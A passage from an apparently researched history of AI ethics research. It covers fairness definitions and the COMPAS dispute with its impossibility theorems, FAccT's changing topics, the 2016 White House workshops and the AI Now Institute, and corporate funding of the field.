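Here Mx and My are the probabilities that the classifier assigns to x and y, and D measures how far apart they are. If two people are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 per cent chance of seeing the best card, the other's chance must be between 60 and 80 per cent. The company can choose whichever rule earns it the most money within these limits, and a computer can find that rule efficiently.

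Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues took the problem from a newspaper, but their solution clearly drew on their earlier research. Dwork had helped to invent differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a database while limiting what they reveal about any one person. It requires that two databases that differ by one record give almost the same results. Dwork and her colleagues pointed out that their definition of fairness generalises this requirement, with people taking the place of databases.

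"Fairness Through Awareness" discussed a simpler condition, statistical parity, under which the people who get an offer have the same demographic make-up as the population. The paper called this inadequate on its own, because a company could make the right share of its offers to a minority but deliberately choose the wrong people, perhaps to make doing business with that minority look unprofitable.

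Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that their own definition required a measure of how similar two borrowers or two job applicants were, and that nobody had a suitable one. They hoped that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose one. Until then, other researchers could prove theorems about the definition but could not easily apply it.

### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

Comparing groups takes much less information. A researcher needs only what a program predicted for each person, what happened, and which group the person belonged to. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released such records for thousands of criminal defendants.

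The defendants had all received scores from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that rates people from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Nobody had collected much evidence on whether such scores were racially biased. The US Attorney General had asked the federal sentencing commission to study the question, but it was not doing so.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and because Florida has strong open-records laws. Journalists' access to data therefore helped determine which example researchers would study for years.

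ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. It counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and treated a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labelled medium or high, as a prediction that they would reoffend. To look for bias, the reporters used a simple table of predictions and outcomes, as a researcher at the Salvation Army had done in a small 2006 study of another risk score.

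| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

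ProPublica and its critics largely agreed about the numbers on COMPAS but disagreed about which of them measured fairness. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten people who received one in each group reoffended. Other critics found that each score from 1 to 10 corresponded to a similar chance of reoffending in both groups.

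ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that it had matched 3.75 per cent to the wrong records. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious error in the data. ProPublica had excluded people whom it could not follow for two years, but only if they had not reoffended. This raised the overall rate of reoffending in the dataset from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. It also inflated the share of people rated higher-risk who reoffended, on which Northpointe had based its defence, but had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica had emphasised.

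### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that the two sides were asking for things that are generally impossible to have together. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used four quantities, which anyone can calculate separately for each group:

- **p, the base rate:** the share of the group who reoffend.
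- **PPV, the positive predictive value:** the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- **FPR, the false positive rate:** the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool rates high risk.
- **FNR, the false negative rate:** the share of people who reoffend whom the tool rates low risk.

Northpointe wanted the PPV to be the same for both groups, and ProPublica wanted the same of the FPR and FNR. But the four quantities depend on one another. In a group of N people, p × N will reoffend, and the tool correctly rates p × N × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If the PPV is 0.6, for example, there are four wrong ratings for every six correct ones. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of people whom the tool wrongly rates high risk. Dividing the result by (1 − p) × N, the number of people who do not reoffend,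 gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the equation gives them different false positive rates. The table below shows this for two imaginary groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
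| Reoffenders rated high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 0.40 | 120 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.17 |

A designer could lower group A's false positive rate to 0.17 and keep the PPV at 0.6, but only by rating far fewer people in group A as high risk. The tool would then miss about 74 per cent of the reoffenders in group A, compared with 40 per cent in group B.

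In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had matched its average positive predictive value and false negative rate in both groups, these base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. The actual rates were 45 and 23 per cent. So most of the gap that ProPublica found would have appeared in any tool of similar accuracy that met Northpointe's standard.

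Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Their three conditions were that a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending in each group, that reoffenders should have the same average score across groups, and that non-reoffenders should also have the same average score across groups. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

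The practical effect depends on how officials use a score. Chouldechova, who called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", considered a policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer sentence. If the rating added a year, then by ProPublica's figures, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants. She also noted that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a high rating may be an advantage.

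### A do-able problem

Researchers use the term group fairness for conditions of this kind, which require some error rate or some property of a score to be the same for different social groups. Group fairness met all three of Fujimura's conditions for a do-able problem. Anyone with ordinary training in statistics or machine learning could work on it. The data were free and fitted on a laptop. The work also had an audience, because the White House had asked for technical help in its review, the COMPAS dispute had attracted wide attention, and researchers could present their results at the workshops. By comparison, researchers who wanted to apply the definition by Dwork and colleagues first needed a measure of similarity that nobody had.

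Group fairness also gave researchers further problems to work on. Once someone had defined a fairness condition, others could ask how to train a classifier that satisfied it, how much less accurate the classifier would be, and which other fairness conditions the definition ruled out.

However, ProPublica's COMPAS study did not create the agenda, since Hardt and Barocas had asked for "meaningful formal fairness properties" a year and a half before it was published. The organisers' training better explains why they raised the question, and the new data help explain why so many people took it up so quickly. Chouldechova reports that two other teams, Kleinberg's and one led by Sam Corbett-Davies, were working on the compatibility of fairness definitions at the same time as she was. This convergence suggests that the problem was tractable, but all three teams had quantitative training, so it doesn't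 show that lawyers or sociologists would have found the question compelling.

There is little evidence that funders chose the subject. The organisers named no grant or sponsor in the calls for papers, and the only outside influence they mentioned was the government's report. Several organisers worked for IBM, Google or Microsoft, and companies later sponsored the conference, but the calls do not show that any employer influenced the questions.

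### From workshop to conference

The new conference, called FAT*, took place at New York University in February 2018. In their call for papers, the organisers invited work from computer science, statistics, the humanities and law. They divided submissions into six areas, including "Theory and Security" and "Measurement and Algorithm Audits", and put law, policy and social science in one area. Under fairness, they listed work on translating legal and ethical ideas into mathematical objectives, as well as studies of how people perceive bias and papers on policy.

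The organisers made some effort to attract other disciplines. boyd, a social scientist who co-chaired the law, policy and social science track, told internet researchers on a mailing list that authors could present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings. Computer scientists often treat a conference paper as the final publication, but social scientists usually need to save their work for a journal. According to the following year's announcement, *CFP*, the conference accepted a quarter of submissions and sold out, with 450 attendees.

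### What the equations leave out

Some researchers objected that a program could treat people equally and still be wrong to use. *The Authority of “Fair” in Machine Learning* (2017) separates three questions: whether it is fair to build a system at all, whether there is a fair technical way to build it, and whether its results are fair. A program that classifies people's mental health might make equally few mistakes about every group and still be something nobody should build. Statistical definitions of fairness don't address that first question, because they apply only after someone has decided to build the system.

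The best-known version of the criticism came from inside the community. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) was written by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi, and both Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had helped to organise the workshops since 2015. Selbst and his co-authors argued that computer scientists abstract away the social setting that makes a decision fair or unfair, and described five "traps" that result. Researchers may study a risk score without studying the judge who reads it and sometimes ignores it. They may move a tool to a setting where people understand fairness differently. They may try to define fairness with a formula, although people settle what is fair through argument and legal procedure. They may overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, or fail to consider that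 the best solution may not involve technology.

The COMPAS data show how the mathematics of fairness can leave out history. The base rate in Chouldechova's equation is supposed to be the share of people who reoffend, but ProPublica could count only arrests. Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit another crime, and police arrest all of those in group A but only three in five of those in group B. The recorded base rates will be 0.5 and 0.3, as in the earlier example, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The table of predictions and outcomes would not show that the gap came from policing. Canadian researchers whom ProPublica cites wrote in 2013 that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

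Defenders of formal work answered in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), by Rediet Abebe, Barocas, Kleinberg and three others. They agreed that technical work cannot replace broader reform but argued that it can support such reform. Researchers can measure a social problem, force an institution to state exactly what it is trying to achieve, show where a technical solution will fail, and use a new technology to draw attention to an old injustice.

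The incompatibility results are a good example of showing where a technical solution will fail, because they mean that no better program could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe. Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out that the conflict between the definitions does not depend on how the risk estimates are made, so replacing COMPAS with a human judge would not remove it. Anyone who sorts people from groups with different recorded rates has to accept some inequality in the results.

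This defence answers the criticism that formal work is useless, but not the criticism that it took up too much of the field's attention. Mathematics can show that a court must choose between two kinds of equality, but not which matters more, whether arrests are an acceptable measure of crime, or whether the court should detain people based on a prediction. Finding out how much attention those questions received required counting papers.

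### Four years of papers

For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues read and classified all 224 papers from the first four conferences (2018 to 2021). They also used software to find themes in the papers' texts and citations, and sent a questionnaire to authors, reviewers and organisers.

| Topic | Share of papers, 2018–2021 |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% |
| Transparency | 26% |
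| Accountability | 26% |
| Long-term impact | 17% |
| Other topics, such as privacy | 31% |

A paper could have more than one topic, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes for social groups, and few considered whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. Papers on accountability mostly proposed technical audits or industry standards, and Laufer and colleagues found very little on regulation or how to enforce it.

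Researchers also often reused the same datasets. Of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, about 19 per cent used Adult Income, which comes from the US census, 17 per cent used COMPAS, and 11 per cent used German Credit, a set of borrower records from 1994. Only 23 papers used original data from the real world. This fits the idea that convenience influenced the agenda, since none of the three datasets was new and all were free. But only 13 papers used COMPAS, so it was less dominant at the conference than its fame might suggest. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), which covers a wider range of conferences and workshops from 2014 to mid-2021, argues that careless use of data has damaged the research.

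The balance was already changing during those four years, as accountability became a more common topic every year and work in law, ethics and social science grew. Selbst and his co-authors wrote the most cited paper in the large group on those subjects. Laufer and colleagues classed 61 per cent of the papers as science or engineering and 30 per cent as humanities, social sciences or arts.

The questionnaire is weaker evidence, because only 60 of the 918 people Laufer and colleagues wrote to replied, and those 60 probably had stronger opinions than the rest. Their views cannot stand for the whole community, but they do show that it was divided. Some complained of "technical/technocratic approaches to fairness" and of papers that improved a technology without asking whether anyone should use it. Others felt that social scientists and activists looked down on engineers, and one asked whether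 the community wanted to do things or to complain about them. On average, respondents rated developing new algorithms highly for intellectual merit but much lower for social benefit and as a future priority.

All five authors had an interest in the result. Three had long been involved in the conference, and one was Kleinberg, who had helped prove an incompatibility theorem and co-written the defence of formal work. They disclosed that they generally thought well of the conference and had begun the study believing it needed more varied topics and politics. Their classification involved judgement, but the automated analyses of texts and citations also found that fairness and machine learning dominated.

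### The balance of topics in 2025 and 2026

FAccT has grown quickly. It accepted 218 of 812 submissions in 2025 (FAccT, 2025) and 325 of 985 in 2026 (FAccT, 2026). A new rule that let authors revise and resubmit promising papers contributed to the rise in acceptances. The organisers had also set out to broaden the conference into what they called a "big tent", and their call for papers for 2025 replaced the earlier areas of interest with a longer list of subjects (FAccT, 2024).

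Nobody has repeated Laufer and colleagues' count for these years, but the organisers sort papers into six "focus areas", and for 2026 they published the main area of every accepted paper.

| Main focus area, 2026 | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
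| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

The largest area covers any test of a system for unfairness, danger, lack of transparency or other harm, as well as research on how to do such tests. It was also the most popular in 2025, when more than half of all submissions listed it, though a submission could list several areas. "Power and practice" is for work that draws on fields such as history and sociology to examine how institutions use data and computers.

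These areas describe what researchers do rather than which value they study, so their shares can't be compared directly with the 69 per cent for fairness. A paper that tests a chatbot for racial bias would count as fairness in the earlier study and as evaluation in this one. But FAccT (2024) assigns methods for making a system fairer to "system development and deployment", which accounted for only a tenth of the papers in 2026. This suggests that designing fairer algorithms, a central aim of the first workshops, is now a relatively small part of the programme, though new statistical definitions of fairness might still appear under evaluation.

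It is less clear that the conference has moved away from computer science. The three areas closest to law, philosophy and the social study of institutions had 100 papers in 2026, or 31 per cent, about the same share as Laufer and colleagues classed as humanities, social sciences or arts in the first four years. The categories differ, and some social science now comes under "experiences and interactions", but the mix of disciplines may have changed less than the organisers' labels.

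Two other analyses partly support the idea that research topics shifted. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) traced themes in 235 papers from FAccT and the field's other main conference. It found that explanation and accountability had recently become more common themes, while general discussions of ethics and norms had become less common. But the sample came from a keyword search on trust, so it may not represent the two conferences as a whole. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose collection includes 942 FAccT papers up to July 2025, found that ethics researchers had begun to study ways of tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, a subject previously studied mainly by AI safety researchers.

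Fairness is still a major topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 30 per cent of the papers that did not engage with the other community's ideas dealt with fairness, justice or inclusive design as a remedy. That figure combines safety and ethics papers, so the share within AI ethics is probably higher.

The 2026 conference, in Montreal, included both approaches. A list from UT Austin iSchool includes a paper on improving fairness for several groups at once in a program that detects the targets of online comments, and a workshop on how people resist AI. Barocas and Hardt had asked for formal definitions of fairness in the same city twelve years earlier. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which Barocas co-wrote and which also appeared at the conference, examines how lenders' long-running fairness programmes work in practice.

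## AI Now and the White House workshops, 2016 to 2026

The first fairness workshop had responded to a White House report on big data. In May 2016 Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced four public workshops on AI, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would co-host with universities and nonprofit organisations. His announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), mentioned both job losses and the difficulty of predicting and controlling complex systems. His office planned to draw on the discussions for a public report later that year.

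The workshops began in Seattle with one on law and governance (Inside Privacy, 2016). Another, in Washington, was about AI for social good. The last two took place nine days apart, one in Pittsburgh on safety and control and one in New York on near-term social and economic effects. Both had the same government sponsor, and Google and Microsoft employees took part in both, but they produced very different lists of problems. The New York workshop, called AI Now, grew into a research institute.

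### Safety and control in Pittsburgh

Carnegie Mellon University hosted the Pittsburgh workshop on 28 June. The organisers wrote in *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that many technical leaders thought doubts about safety had become the main limit on the use of AI. Their example was a self-driving car driving through roadworks on a rainy night. Such a car is hard to make safe because it depends on its surroundings and its users. The task is harder still if the car meets other companies' systems that are learning, or if it keeps learning itself, because its behaviour may then change after engineers have tested it.

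William Scherlis, who organised the workshop, directed the university's Institute for Software Research. He said there was a "window of opportunity" to build safety into how engineers design AI systems while the practice was still forming (Spice, 2016, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*). He wanted to do so without giving up too much of what the systems could do.

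The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists 17 panel speakers for the public day. Nine worked at universities, four for companies and four for the US government. After an opening session on applications, the panels covered AI algorithms, mathematical reasoning and systems engineering, and none was about law, work or discrimination.

Some speakers had links to earlier safety agendas. Thomas Dietterich and Manuela Veloso held grants from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. The speakers at a smaller technical meeting the day before included Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, and Dario Amodei, who had just published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But most of the people on the programme came from established parts of computer science and engineering, and the organisers' examples were systems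 already coming into use, such as vehicles and hospital software.

### AI Now in New York

New York University's Information Law Institute hosted AI Now on 7 July. The event's chairs were Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft who studied the social effects of data and computing, and Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google and had founded its Open Research group. According to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), the event focused on social inequality, health, labour and ethics. Crawford told the audience that the underlying questions were who would benefit most from AI systems, "who gets to decide how these systems work", and who would face the risks.

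GeekWire reported on several of the talks. Latanya Sweeney, who directed Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, described her study of a Google advertising program that offered to look up arrest records when someone searched for a name that sounded Black. She said that she had asked Google to change the program and that the company had chosen not to. Alicia Glen, a deputy mayor of New York, warned that AI could discriminate whether or not anyone intended it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke about his company's work with a London hospital on eye disease and the panels of patients and clinicians the company consulted.

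Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who studies how people interact with machines, asked whether there was any reason to think a robot could care for old people. She suggested paying human carers more, or finding better ways for old people to live together. She was asking whether anyone should build such a robot, while an engineer at the Pittsburgh workshop might have asked how to stop it from dropping someone.

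| | Safety and control, Pittsburgh | AI Now, New York |
|---|---|---|
| University host | Carnegie Mellon, a centre of computer science | NYU's Information Law Institute |
| Organisers | A software engineering researcher | A social researcher at Microsoft and the founder of a Google research group |
| Speakers' fields | Machine learning, robotics, mathematical verification, systems engineering, security policy | Privacy, the study of people and machines, city government, industry |
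| Main question | How can engineers make AI systems safe and show that they are? | Who gains from AI, who controls it and who bears the risk? |
| Typical example | A self-driving car in roadworks | Advertisements that suggest a person has an arrest record |

The contributors' training differed in much the same way as their questions did. How distant the risks were does not explain the contrast, since both workshops dealt mainly with systems in use or close to it. Employers do not explain it either, since people from both Microsoft and Google contributed to both lists. Microsoft employed Horvitz and Jeannette Wing, who spoke in Pittsburgh, as well as Crawford. Google employed Amodei and Sarah Loos, who also spoke in Pittsburgh, as well as Whittaker, and it owned Suleyman's company.

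This is suggestive but not conclusive. OSTP announced the titles and hosts at the same time, so the hosts may have chosen the subjects, or OSTP may have looked for hosts to suit them. Anyone organising a meeting on "safety and control" will also naturally invite engineers.

Sweeney pointed out that manufacturers submit many physical products to safety tests, and proposed something similar for some AI systems. The Pittsburgh organisers also wanted ways to assure people that a system was safe. But the Pittsburgh panels treated setting the standard for safety largely as a matter for engineers, whereas Sweeney wanted elected officials to control the norms that AI systems follow.

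OSTP also invited written comments and received 161, as Felten and Lyons (2016) reported. One came from MIRI, whose concerns lay much further in the future than those of either workshop. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the government's final report "very promising" because it recommended research on AI's longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they would bring.

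### The case for the near term

The announcement that Robohub reprinted listed five themes for AI Now and set a horizon of five to ten years. By July, financial markets was no longer one of the themes, and the organisers published no explanation. Crawford and Whittaker were already involved when the White House announced the workshop series, since *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* (Darrow, 2016) named both among the scheduled speakers.

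Crawford argued for the near term on the grounds that inequality, health, labour and ethics were "the structural issues of the present", and that people were increasingly dependent on AI systems. The Puerto Rico priorities had defended long-term research as a kind of insurance against an unlikely disaster. Crawford did not need such an argument, because researchers could already document the harms she described. Sweeney had measured the arrest advertisements, and ProPublica had published its study of COMPAS six weeks before the symposium.

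Ease of study probably mattered too, although the organisers did not give it as a reason. Much social research relies on interviews, observation and public records. A sociologist can interview nurses about working with a diagnostic program only after it is in use. MIRI's mathematicians, by contrast, could study an ideal reasoner without waiting for anyone to build one.

The first AI Now report appeared in September 2016 and kept the symposium's four themes. Most of its recommendations would help researchers study AI systems and their effects or encourage the profession to improve itself. Several were for more research on how to measure whether a system is accurate and fair, and on what happens to people after an organisation starts using it. Another was for the US government to clarify that its computer fraud and copyright laws did not forbid researchers to investigate AI systems. The rest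 included fairer treatment of workers managed by software, more diversity among AI developers, and new professional codes of ethics.

### From symposium to institute

The second symposium was held at the MIT Media Lab in July 2017 and included an invitation-only workshop. In Microsoft's *AINow Symposium Recap* (2017), a participant recalled that every guest was asked which issue the community most needed to address in the next 12 months. The guests gave short talks under four headings that the organisers had chosen in advance. They could influence the details of the next report, but the organisers had already settled its structure.

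The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) covered those areas. Crawford and Whittaker were among its authors and still listed their company posts beside their names. Solon Barocas, a founder of the fairness workshops, edited the report with the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. The chapter on bias discussed the sources of bias in a system and the lack of diversity among AI researchers. The chapter on labour discussed job losses, the nature of work and the redistribution of income.

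When the AI Now Institute (2017) announced the report in October, it also called for core public institutions to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. This demand was much stronger than those of the year before.

The institute formally opened at New York University that November. Crawford and Whittaker believed they were entering a nearly empty field. Gershgorn (2017), in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger*, wrote that there was "almost no academic or corporate research to be found" on how AI affects society. This exaggerated the gap, since researchers had been presenting work on discrimination by software at the fairness workshops for three years. It was closer to the truth for research on labour, or on how hospitals and courts use AI.

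According to a news article reposted on downes.ca, the institute partnered with eight of the university's schools, including law and education. Its advisory board included Sherrilyn Ifill of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a California supreme court justice, a former White House technology official, Suleyman of DeepMind, and Cynthia Dwork, who had helped write "Fairness Through Awareness".

| Announced May 2016 | Symposium, July 2016 | Report, 2017 | Report, 2018 |
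|---|---|---|---|
| Social inequality | Social inequality | Bias and inclusion | Bias and inclusion |
| Labour | Labour | Labour and automation | Labour and automation |
| Healthcare | Health | Rights and liberties | Rights and liberties |
| Ethics | Ethics | Ethics and governance | Safety and critical infrastructure |
| Financial markets | | | |

Not all the rows follow a single theme through time. Labour remained a theme throughout, while inequality narrowed to bias and inclusion. Health lost its own heading after 2016, when the institute began to treat it as one of many areas where people use AI. The institute added rights and liberties in 2017 and dropped ethics as a theme in 2018, when its report included a chapter called "Why Ethics is Not Enough".

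### Demands on companies and governments

In *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) explained why they were dissatisfied with ethics. Companies and other organisations had published many sets of ethical principles that year, often in response to public concern. Studies had found that such principles had little measurable effect on how people develop software unless they were enforced. The first AI Now report had called for new codes of ethics about two years earlier, so this was a change of mind.

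The 2018 report had ten recommendations, of which four told companies what to do and three called for government action.

| Addressed to | Recommendations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4 | Give up trade secrecy for software they supply to governments; put ordinary employees on the board; protect workers who refuse a project on ethical grounds |
| Governments | 3 | Let existing agencies, such as those for health or education, regulate AI in their own areas; restrict facial recognition; apply laws on truth in advertising |
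| Others | 3 | Fund lawsuits and labour organising; trace an AI system's full supply chain; teach AI outside computer science departments |

Whittaker and colleagues had practical reasons for preferring existing agencies to a single national AI safety body. An aviation regulator already knows what can go wrong in an aircraft, but a general AI regulator would have to learn about hospitals, schools and courts all at once.

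AI Now's researchers were most sceptical about affect recognition, software that claims to detect a person's emotions or character from their face. They wrote that no robust scientific evidence supported such claims, and compared the technology to phrenology, the old belief that skull shape reveals character. In 2018 they asked for strict regulation, and in the institute's 2019 report they asked regulators to ban affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives.

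Whittaker and colleagues also criticised the mathematical approach to fairness, arguing that formulas that ignore history and politics would almost certainly miss something important and could "paper over deeper problems". They wanted researchers to keep working on fairness but to look beyond equal error rates. Roel Dobbe, a co-author, later made a similar criticism of technical safety research when he co-wrote the 2024 reply to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

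The report opened with the year's scandals. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to try to influence elections. Google employees had protested against the company's work on AI for Project Maven, the US military's drone surveillance programme. The US immigration agency had changed a risk-assessment program so that it recommended detention for everyone. Several of the recommendations closely match these events. In 2018 the institute's founders asked companies to protect the people who write software, whereas in 2016 they had asked for better treatment of workers managed by it.

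### Who paid for it

The first symposium had the support of Google Open Research, which Whittaker had founded, and Microsoft Research, where Crawford worked. The announcement did not give amounts. Microsoft's *Recap* (2016) described Crawford as being there to "represent Microsoft".

In October 2017, as the institute was taking shape, the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for a post at AI Now to guide research on AI and civil rights, to run from January 2018 to August 2020. This is the clearest case of a funder paying for research on a particular subject.

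The AI Now Institute left the university in mid-2022. It now says it takes no money from corporate donors, "including the tech industry we aim to hold accountable". InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, names five funders as of June 2024: the Ford, Mozilla and Open Society foundations, Luminate, and the Omidyar Network. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, set up the last two. The institute's policy therefore allows funding that comes from technology fortunes, as long as it doesn't come from technology companies.

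The Ford Foundation was still a supporter in November 2025, when it approved a one-year grant of $367,500. The grant's title begins *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* and later mentions "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry". General support lets an organisation decide how to spend the money, unlike the 2017 grant, which was for a single post.

### Data centres and policy campaigns

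AI Now describes itself today as a policy research institute. Its leaders advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI from 2021. Amba Kak, a former policy adviser at Mozilla, has helped direct the institute since 2022. Its main subjects are commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few companies, and the lack of public accountability.

In October 2026 the AI Now Institute and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York. The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, supported a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres there and argued that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable. The 2016 organisers had dropped finance from their programme, but the institute now returned to the subject in another form, publishing a conversation in which the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor discussed the economic risks of the trillions of dollars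 going into AI.

AI Now once held a symposium with support from Google and Microsoft. The institute still produces research, but now uses much of it to help officials and the public oppose what companies are doing.

### Training, money or events?

The broad subjects of 2016 fit the founders' backgrounds. Before AI Now existed, Crawford had helped found the Council for Big Data, Ethics and Society, a group connected with the US National Science Foundation. In NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, she said that the introduction of powerful tools is "deeply connected to power". People trained to study institutions often start from that idea, and they can use the same methods to study biased sentencing software and working conditions. In the 2018 report, Whittaker and colleagues recommended training like the founders', writing that computer science departments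 do not teach people to study the social world.

Experience inside companies may explain other choices. Whittaker and colleagues wanted auditors to trace an AI system back through its data, its components and the low-paid people who label images or moderate content. They also knew that trade secrecy could stop an audit. Someone who has worked at Google or Microsoft is likely to think of these things sooner than an outsider.

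Corporate funding is a weaker explanation for the agenda. If Google and Microsoft had controlled the agenda, it should have been gentler. Sweeney criticised Google at the first symposium, which Google had helped pay for. By 2018 Whittaker and colleagues were writing about Google's military work and Microsoft employees' demand that their company end its contracts with the immigration agency, while the two founders still listed their company posts on the title page. They also blamed a "highly concentrated AI sector" for the lack of accountability, about three and a half years before the institute became independent. Company support may have kept other criticisms out of print, but the published reports became harsher before the institute gave up corporate money, not after.

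AI Now was already working on civil rights when the Ford Foundation approved its grant in 2017. The institute published a report with a section on rights and liberties that same month, and must have begun writing it earlier. Ford and the founders may have discussed the subject before then, but the grant probably expanded work that the institute already wanted to do.

Public events are a stronger alternative to training as an explanation for the agenda. The White House gave the founders their first large audience and probably some of their framing, since "near-term" was in the workshop's title. The 2018 demands came months after the protests at Google. However, labour and bias remained main headings from 2016 to 2018. If events had also determined the subjects, those headings should have changed with the news.

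Some of these events were partly the founders' own doing. In November 2018, a month before the report appeared, Whittaker helped organise a walkout by Google employees over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The report recommended that companies deal with workplaces that "exclude, harass, or systemically undervalue people".

The institute says that events have more influence on its recent work. It describes its approach as finding and using "actionable policy windows", meaning that it concentrates on a subject when officials are ready to act. But it had often studied the subject already. In 2018 Crawford and the research group SHARE Lab published a map of the labour, data and natural resources behind a single Amazon Echo speaker, and in its report that year the institute called for a full account of the energy AI uses. In 2026 the dispute over data centres in New York gave the institute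 an opportunity to campaign on the same question.

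## Company money and the dispute over it in AI ethics

AI Now started with support from Google and Microsoft and later refused company money. Many other AI ethics researchers continued to accept it, and some worked for the companies whose products they studied. These ties to companies became a public controversy in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models.

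### Who paid for the research

Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that Google and Microsoft were the only corporate sponsors of the fairness workshops in 2016. By 2019 DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter had joined them as sponsors of the conference that became FAccT. Companies also hired many of the field's best-known researchers and gave grants to others.

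In January 2017, Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which aimed to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI. The fund was nearly four times the total of the Future of Life Institute's 37 grants. According to GeekWire, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta gave $1 million each. About three quarters of the money therefore came from two internet fortunes. The first grants, described in MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, went to nine organisations and covered media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles.

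The US National Science Foundation (NSF) shared the cost of its main programme on fairness with Amazon. Each planned to spend about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). They wanted "computational research focused on fairness in AI", according to Columbia University's *NSF Program on Fairness in AI in Collaboration with Amazon* (2021). The topics included transparency, explanation, accountability, ways to reduce bias, new algorithms, tests of fairness, and participatory design, in which the people a system affects help to design it. For the 2021 competition, NSF set project budgets of $600,000 to $1 million, several times the size of the average research grant in the Future of Life Institute's competition.

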